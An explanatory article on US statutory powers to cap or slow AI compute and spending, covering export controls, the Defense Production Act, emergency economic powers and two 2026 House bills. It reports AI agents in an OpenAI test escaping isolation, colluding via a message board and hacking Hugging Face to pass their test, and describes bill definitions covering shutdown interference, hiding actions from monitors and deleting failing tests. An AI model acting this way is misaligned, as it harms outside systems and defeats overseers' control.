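# Statutory powers to limit or slow AI computing and AI spending

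## What is a power to throttle AI compute?

A power to throttle AI compute is a legal authority that lets a public official cap, slow or suspend the computing power used for advanced artificial intelligence. A law granting this power must specify who may use it, what they may order, and the trigger, which is the fact or finding that must exist before they act. It usually also needs a ceiling, a legal maximum on the compute itself or on what the official may demand.

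The United States has no statute of this kind for AI. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) finds that Congress has enacted no federal regime for halting AI, and that state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no one the power to interrupt a system. To limit compute, the government must therefore use statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, or ask for new ones. A related question is whether the executive branch may slow the government's own spending on AI.

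### Compute, and why it is easier to regulate than ideas

Compute is the processing work that specialised chips do for an AI system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI. Developers use compute at two stages, training and inference. During training, the chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, or weights, until the model performs well. During inference, the chips run the finished model to answer a request or carry out a task.

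AI compute is usually counted in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model is usually measured by the total number of operations used to train it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, uses the same figure to define a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models.

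A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips running nonstop would need about 116 days, and a hundred thousand would need less than twelve. Either way, the job takes about 28 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour, that costs about $56 million. Real runs take longer and cost more because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Still, a lawmaker can write a limit in operations, chips, chip-hours, electricity or money and convert roughly from one to another.

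Regulators are drawn to compute largely because the other inputs to AI are hard to control. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Talented people are difficult to count, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state can control them. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects. Two users cannot have the same processing time at once, and whoever holds a chip can cut a user off by disconnecting it. Large training runs need thousands of chips in one place, with so much power and cooling that they are hard to hide.

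The supply of AI chips is also concentrated in a few companies. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands built. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. A government that wants to know who can train a frontier model therefore has few suppliers to check.

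The argument is much stronger for training than for inference. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that favours an international halt to frontier development.) Most AI compute goes to inference because millions of people query the same models, but each copy needs little. The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A power over compute is therefore most effective before a dangerous model exists. Once copies have spread, officials would have to police small clusters everywhere.

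Lawmakers have so far written their thresholds for the training stage, as *Beyond Training* (2026) observes of the European Union's AI Act and the Biden order. Even at that stage, a fixed threshold allows more capable models every year. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 annually.

### Two kinds of budget

A "budget" for AI can mean two things, and the law treats them in nearly opposite ways. One is a developer's compute budget, which is the compute, or the money to buy it, that a private company sets aside for a purpose. Some of it goes to making systems more powerful, called capability spending, and some to making them safer. The company may spend as it likes unless a law forbids it, so an official who wants to cut that budget needs a legal power to do so.

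A company may spend its money unless a law forbids it, but a government agency may spend nothing until Congress passes an appropriation, a law that permits the agency to commit public money for a stated purpose and period. After that, officials generally have to use the money as Congress directed, and a president who wants to slow the spending needs legal authority to hold it back.

The two budgets also affect different people. Private industry held most AI compute in 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, and governments set up programmes such as the National AI Research Resource in the United States and the AI Research Resource in Britain partly to give academics access to compute. Freezing that public money would mainly affect university researchers and have little effect on a frontier laboratory that pays for its own data centres. Anyone who proposes to "cut the AI budget" as a safety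 measure therefore needs to specify which budget they mean.

### From statute to order

Under US law, limiting a private company's compute would normally take a statute, a rule and an order. Congress passes a statute that gives an official or agency a power and sets its bounds. The agency then adopts a rule, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments, to settle what the statute left open, such as how to count operations when a company trains a model in several stages. An official then issues an order to a named company under the rule. A court can set aside an order that exceeds the rule or a rule that exceeds the statute.

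An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can pass on a power that a statute gives the president, or one of the few that the Constitution gives the president directly, and it can direct agencies in how to use their own powers. It cannot create a power that neither a statute nor the Constitution supplies. In the classic case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War, because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution authorised it.

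Biden's executive order on AI stayed within that limit by basing its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which already let the government demand information from industry. But a president can revoke an executive order without a vote in Congress, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

An executive order may do little by itself, as Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 shows. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to strengthen the government's cyber defences and to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing,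 preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Deleting that sentence would not give any agency a licensing power, because the order has no such power to grant.

The same limit applies to money. Under the order, the White House budget director is to find out whether existing grant programmes have funds that could go to applicants working on AI tools for detecting software vulnerabilities. The order adds no new funds, and section 5 makes all of it subject to existing law and to "the availability of appropriations".

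### The forms a limit can take

The simplest form of this power is a cap. Barnett describes a proposed international regime in which states would ban every training run above a set number of operations and gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres to check compliance.

Under a licensing system, by contrast, nobody may begin until an official agrees. Sastry and colleagues report proposals to require a licence for access to large amounts of compute. Critics replied that licensing would keep out new competitors, centralise power and give established firms a chance to capture the regulator.

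Emergency orders let an official act when they judge a danger too urgent for the ordinary procedure. The closest American example so far restricted access to models and affected compute only indirectly. On 12 June 2026 the government told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its newest systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had a stake in the matter, but Perez also notes that the directive remains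 unpublished and its legal basis unstated, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the official stayed within the law. Two House bills of July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, would put emergency powers over AI into statute.

When supply is short, an official can also slow one use by putting others ahead of it. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board allocated steel, copper and aluminium among manufacturers, and a government could in principle do the same with AI chips. Sastry and colleagues list "changing the overall pace of AI progress" as one thing that allocating compute might achieve.

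The mildest form is a condition on funding. For example, an agency might offer a university time on a public supercomputer, provided that no training run exceeds a certain size. The university can decline, so the limit binds only those who accept.

Officials can cause much the same delay by doing nothing, but this can be unlawful withholding. The executive breaks the law if it withholds money that Congress has appropriated and does not follow the procedures in impoundment law. If an agency delays a licence, permit or other decision that it has a duty to make, a court can order it to act.

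### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws, with safeguards reduced for the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps, got around controls meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to look for a way to pass their test.

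Independent investigators, whose report Perez summarises, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, and found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had earlier failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

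The model mainly responsible was an internal research system that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a rule that takes effect only when a product reaches the public would not have covered it. The agents were also past the training stage. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort, which is inference compute. It says the message board let them pool computing power across separate test runs. A ceiling on training, if legislators had set it low enough, might have kept such a model from existing, but it would not have limited the model's use once it existed.

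Days after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI laboratories called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets "pacing" as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level appear in a jurisdiction.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow down improvements to their models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one in July could, he feared, take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The essay gives no measurements to support this forecast.

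Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. The second step is the one that leads to legislation. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, and agreements between competitors to restrict output are suspect under US antitrust law.

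President Trump rejected the idea two days later. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that on social media he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, as saying that companies could slow down by themselves if they wished, and that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium. But Johnson's point that companies could slow down by themselves directly challenges the case for a statutory power, which depends on the belief that rivals will not slow down, or cannot safely agree to, unless the law makes them.

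Trump also wrote in his reply that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Whether that power extends to their compute depends on existing statutes.

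## Which existing federal powers could limit AI compute?

The executive branch has applied three existing statutes to AI. Congress wrote the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control what leaves the country, the Defense Production Act of 1950 to secure supplies for national defence, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to let presidents act against foreign threats in an emergency. An order limiting a domestic training run would have to serve one of those purposes.

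### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act requires the president to control "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of items under US jurisdiction. A reexport goes from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use inside a single foreign country, so neither term covers a sale between two American companies. The act assigns the work to the Secretary of Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security decides which items need a licence for which destinations.

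This power does not expire, and few procedures slow its use. The Bureau can issue a rule without first taking public comments. Companies cannot sue under the statute normally used to challenge agency decisions, but they can still argue in court that an order exceeds the Bureau's authority under the act or violates the Constitution.

The act applies inside the United States in one respect. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the act treats the release as an export to that person's home country. This rule on "deemed exports" matters to AI laboratories because they employ many foreign researchers.

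Since October 2022 the Bureau has used the act mainly to keep advanced AI chips from China. It scores each chip by "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Under the October 2023 version of the rules, exporters need a licence to send a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more to China or several dozen other countries.

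### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau went from restricting certain buyers to rationing compute among countries. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could keep buying with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred from buying. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, could buy only up to an allocated amount.

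Each country's allocation for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million points of total processing performance, or about 50,000 H100s. When a buyer in one of these countries applied for a licence, the Bureau would add the chips' scores to a running total for that country. It would presume approval until the total reached the allocation, and refuse licences after that. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its allocation.

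A buyer could import up to 26.9 million points a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using any of the country's allocation, so the allocation did not constrain most universities and hospitals. Large cloud companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for a status that let them build abroad under separate limits. Companies with this status could place no more than 7 per cent of their AI compute in any one middle-group country, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

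The rule limited how many chips a country could acquire but did not directly limit training runs. Because chips can operate for years, a country that had used its whole allocation could still train one frontier model after another. Fifty thousand H100s running at full speed would need about 23 days to reach the frontier-model threshold of 10^26 operations. The ceiling did limit how large and how fast a country's AI industry could grow, and it gave Washington something to offer in exchange for security promises.

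The Trump administration announced the end of the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It said that the rule "stifled American innovation" (quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*) and had harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that the Bureau rescinded the rule, while *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, says that the administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. One administration created the ceiling and the next abandoned it within four months, without a vote in Congress on either decision.

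The older controls on chip performance remained in force. In January 2026 the Bureau loosened them for China by agreeing to consider export applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 on processing performance and have limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200. Under a new cap, the total processing performance of a chip model's shipments to China may not exceed half that of its shipments to American customers.

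Another policy comes closer to regulating training itself, but it applies to particular training runs only because of who will use the resulting model. On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau warned companies that they may need a licence to supply chips or cloud computing if they know a customer will use them to train a model for weapons or military intelligence in China or another embargoed country.

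### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government's June 2026 order against Anthropic was also an export control. According to Anthropic's later account, summarised in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the technique and said it had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

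The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Bureau confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Harvard Law Review notes that Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the order, although Perez described its legal basis as unstated. One ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

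Neither ground fits well. The military-intelligence regulation applies to a defined set of countries, while Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff. A more serious problem is that a customer who sends a question to Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. It also notes that Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the Bureau power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the Bureau already had that power.

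The government's best reply is that access can leak the technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. An essay in the Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can often reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive as applied to customers, but it would not protect staff who handle the weights, because the essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

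Commerce lifted the licence requirement in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, the second model. On 30 June it dropped the requirement for both models, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. Because Commerce has withdrawn the order, a court may never decide that question.

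The episode shows how quickly the government can act under this statute. With one signature and no hearing, Commerce caused Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, along with all the inference compute that served their customers. But the order did not restrict Anthropic's chips or training, and it affected American users only indirectly.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act applies directly to domestic industry. Title I, codified under *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president require a company to perform contracts that promote the national defence before its other work. It also lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and to whatever extent he considers necessary or appropriate for the national defence. Chips are materials, data centres are facilities, and rented computing time is arguably a service.

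Presidents have delegated most of this authority to the Secretary of Commerce, who runs a system of rated orders. The federal procurement rules on *Priorities and Allocations* describe two ratings, DO and DX. A DX order goes ahead of a DO order, and both go ahead of ordinary commercial orders. If the Pentagon placed a rated order for 20,000 AI chips, the supplier would have to fill it before a private laboratory's order.

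Allocation goes further, because Commerce's regulations provide for orders that require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, divert a facility to another purpose, or use no more than a stated quantity for a given programme. The federal government has hardly used allocation since the early Cold War, although in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country without the agency's approval.

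The act lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would limit such control to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days if the president personally reported to Congress that it was essential.

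In practice, presidents use the Defense Production Act to increase supply. Congressional Research Service (2026) lists the response to COVID-19, support for Ukraine, clean energy, and domestic minerals among recent purposes. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reports the latest example, a plan to spend $150 million on expanding petrol and diesel output.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act contains the power that the government has used on AI developers. The U.S. Code section on *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony as needed to administer the act. It also lets him collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Officials can use this authority to find out how much compute a company has, but not to reduce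 it.

Title VII is also relevant to the agreements between companies that Amodei proposed in September. If the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, he may invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement under government supervision. Companies that keep to an approved agreement gain a defence against antitrust suits. AI developers could in principle use this procedure to agree on a slower pace. The agreement would have to help "provide for the national defense", and the Attorney General would have to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Any company could refuse to join.

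Most of the act is temporary and is now due to expire on 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a bill text from August, replaced the earlier expiry date of 30 September with the December one, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) confirms that the stopgap funding law signed in early September extended the government's defence-production authorities. A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would add five years to the September date. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reported on 29 October that Congress had yet to choose between a full-year budget package and another short extension.

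The Defense Production Act could lapse again. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone says that during a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, though they can arguably place rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating. The power to demand information continues for two years after the act expires. The provision on voluntary agreements has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

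### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. He must first declare a national emergency. He may then "regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" almost any use or transfer of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury Department usually administers the resulting sanctions.

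Treasury has already used this act to issue a prohibition based on training compute. Its outbound-investment rule, in force since January 2025, bars Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. Treasury has also forbidden Americans to supply some cloud services to Russia. Both measures restrict what Americans may do for foreigners, but neither limits the compute that American companies use for themselves.

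The main obstacle to using the act at home is that it requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property being controlled. An American laboratory that trains a model in its own data centre poses no obvious foreign threat, and its chips are American property. A government lawyer might argue that foreign funds own shares in many AI companies, and that "any interest" in property is a broad phrase. The president would still need a threat with a foreign source, and agents that escape from an American company's test environment would not qualify. The act also forbids controls on "informational materials", and Legion LegalTech has argued that these include a model and its answers. The Supreme Court narrowed the act further in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), which held that it does not authorise tariffs.

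### The reporting thresholds of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on two of these statutes. Under the Defense Production Act, it required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. Anyone who acquired a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, also had to report its location and total computing power.

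Biden's order relied on the emergency powers act for its foreign provisions. It told Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computing to train large models that could aid cyberattacks. Commerce published that proposal in January 2024. In September it proposed a second rule, which would have turned the domestic reporting duty into a quarterly survey. Commerce had not finalized either rule when Trump revoked the order.

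The 10^26 threshold did not limit model size, since a company could comply with all of these requirements and train a model of any size. The revocation did not change either statute, so a later president could restore the reporting duty with a new order. A company might object, however, that requiring regular reports on unreleased software goes beyond a study of the industrial base.

### Could the president cap a domestic training run today?

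The allocation power in Title I provides the strongest support for Trump's claim that the government already has "tremendous" regulatory power over AI companies. The statute covers facilities as well as goods and lets the president decide the extent of an allocation, and Commerce's regulations provide for orders that set a maximum quantity. The act's definition of "national defense" includes protecting critical infrastructure. After July 2026, an official could argue that a swarm of uncontrolled agents threatens that infrastructure, and that limiting the compute behind such agents protects it. An order to one laboratory might not require the special findings on scarcity, because it would not control the general distribution of chips in the civilian market.

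The problem with this argument is that to "allocate" something means to decide who gets it. Commerce's regulations reserve allocation for cases where priority orders cannot meet defence needs, or where using them would badly disrupt the economy. A cap that left chips idle would neither relieve a shortage nor send chips to a defence programme. Congress also wrote explicit restrictive powers into the original act, which let presidents set ceilings on wages and prices and control consumer credit, but Taxpayers for Common Sense records that it allowed those titles to expire. A court would probably hesitate to find a general power to restrain an industry in the titles that remain. The Biden administration worried about the same risks and relied on the same statute, but only to require reports.

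The allocation power could more plausibly support a narrower order. Suppose the president found that the country urgently needed computing to find and repair flaws in hospital and power-grid software, and ordered a laboratory to devote half of a cluster to that work for three months. This would be an allocation in the ordinary sense, and it would slow the laboratory's next training run. But the order would have to rest on a genuine defence need, the government would normally have to pay for what it used, and the delay would last only as long as the work.

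Commerce could use export law to slow AI training indirectly, by requiring a licence before foreign nationals work with the weights or source code of an unreleased frontier model. A laboratory that lost many of its researchers this way would train more slowly. This approach avoids the weakest point in the Fable order, because those employees do handle the technology itself. Commerce would still have to justify the control as a limit on exports. The burden would also depend on the nationality of a company's staff, so a laboratory that employed only Americans could train a model of any size.

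## What could officials order under the 2026 bills in Congress?

Two U.S. House bills of July 2026 would create the emergency power over AI that existing statutes lack. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, by Ted Lieu (D-California), would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, by Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would give it to the Secretary of Commerce.

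Each bill would let an official restrict a particular company after making a particular finding. The restriction could probably be a compute limit, though neither bill itself sets a ceiling on compute. Lieu's bill mainly covers models that customers already use, while the Obernolte–Trahan bill also covers training and a laboratory's own use of its models.

### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

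The AI Kill Switch Act applies to a company that operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers that system to others, for example as an online service. The company and its affiliates must also have together earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A system is covered if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power, at the American cloud price that the Secretary determines. At two dollars per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 1.8 × 10^26 operations if the chips never sit idle. The dollar threshold is therefore roughly equivalent to the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations.

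The Secretary must update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The factors to consider include the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the systems, how developers release their weights, and anything else the Secretary finds relevant. The text does not forbid lowering the thresholds. The only fixed exemption is for organisations that operate or offer a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

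The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security that helps protect computer networks and critical infrastructure. An agency rule would first require each covered company to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The company would also have to report any covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

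### What counts as an incident

The emergency power becomes available once the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

The other three kinds of covered incident require no harm. The first is interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down. The second is a system hiding a capability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it. The third is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives serious examples of lost control, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. But the general definition is broad enough to include a coding agent that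 deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault. In such a case, the main limit on the Secretary is that any order must be proportionate.

An event counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave under controlled conditions to find its flaws. The exclusion makes sense because laboratories provoke deception and sabotage in tests to study such behavior, and they might test less if every bad result could lead to a government order.

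The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test at the time. A government lawyer would argue that the bill's exclusion for red-teaming stopped applying once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The company's lawyer would reply that the evaluation was still running and that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

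Another doubt is whether the coverage tests reach that case, because they refer to customers and revenue for "such technology" and OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible. A strict reading covers a company only for the systems it sells, though a looser one would also cover the internal models of a company that qualifies through its public ones. The drafters could remove both doubts in a sentence or two. Until they do, the bill is weakest in cases like the most alarming events of July.

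### Could the Secretary order a throttle?

When writing the rule on off switches under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to respond in steps that match the severity and immediacy of a risk. One step is to throttle a system's inference rate, user access or "compute allocation". Others are to disable a capability, suspend the system, shut it down, or move operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

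The emergency clause does not cite these steps. It lets the Secretary order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which "may include" stopping inference, cutting off users, suspending particular accounts and shutting the system down. A company ordered to halve its compute could argue that Congress wrote "throttling" elsewhere and left it out of the emergency power.

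The Secretary would have the better argument, because the words "may include" introduce examples and a proportionate response to a minor incident will often be milder than a shutdown. A milder order could still be hard to carry out. The Secretary only has to *consider* the graduated steps when writing the rule. If the final rule requires only the off switch, a company may have no tested way to run a model on a quarter of its usual compute when an order arrives.

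The bill clearly lets the Secretary stop a live model, but it may not let the Secretary stop a training run. It calls its graduated steps a "deployment-corrections framework", and none of the measures it names mentions training. To stop a training run, the Secretary would have to rely on the bill's general wording about proportionate action, and judges often interpret general wording in light of the examples that follow it.

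### Appeals, penalties and the missing end date

A company under an order would have to preserve the system's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify compliance through audits, remote data or inspections. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and each action ordered, but the bill sets no deadline.

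The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order remains in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company may also petition the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no standard of review, so general administrative law would presumably supply the standard.

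Violating the emergency provisions could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, in both cases after notice and a hearing. A company that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times that amount.

The AI Kill Switch Act softens this threat by not treating a failure caused by a technical defect as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This provision has no exception for emergency orders, so a company whose off switch failed during an emergency could apparently avoid a penalty by repairing it within that period.

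Orders under the bill have no expiry date, and the bill does not specify when the Secretary should lift them. It also gives the company no later chance to seek release if its first petition fails. An order that was reasonable at first could therefore continue long after the company had fixed the fault, unless the Secretary ended it or the court set it aside.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Most of the FRONTIER Act concerns disclosure and auditing. Its requirements increase with company size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A large frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and undergo a yearly audit. A very large one, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also give a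 licensed outside verifier continuing access to its records.

Section 8 contains the emergency power, which has no revenue or spending test. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so a company could receive an order even if it had no product or customers. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. Commerce could raise this threshold by regulation but could not lower it.

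The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold, so a company halfway through a training run might argue that no frontier model exists yet and the Secretary has nothing to restrict. The government would answer that section 8 expressly covers "development" and that the bill counts a company as a frontier developer from the moment it starts training. The government is probably right, because otherwise an order against development could never come in time to prevent a new model.

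### What the Secretary of Commerce must find

The Secretary must find that a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

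The harm must also come about in one of three ways. The model might help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon by providing assistance that is not publicly available. Acting without meaningful human oversight, it might carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

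The definition of "imminent" makes the test less strict than it looks. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". An official could therefore argue that only the *risk* has to exist today, even if the disaster would come a year from now. A company would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost redundant. The bill does not settle which reading is correct, and the scope of the whole power depends on the answer.

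The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and main reasons. If Commerce has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary must apply them and attach the result. But section 8 does not require Commerce to publish any methods, and this duty would not apply if it never did. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would administer the rest of the act, but does not need that official's agreement.

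Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to Commerce, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over it. A licensed verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, observes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve no harm, while the government can act only on large events. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification and supports the bill, makes a similar point. It wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps in their safety measures before a catastrophe is imminent.

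### What a FRONTIER order could restrict

An order may suspend or restrict all or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use. It can apply to particular people, purposes or channels of access, and can depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. For example, the Secretary could forbid a laboratory from letting a model write code for its successor, or allow this only on computers not connected to the internet.

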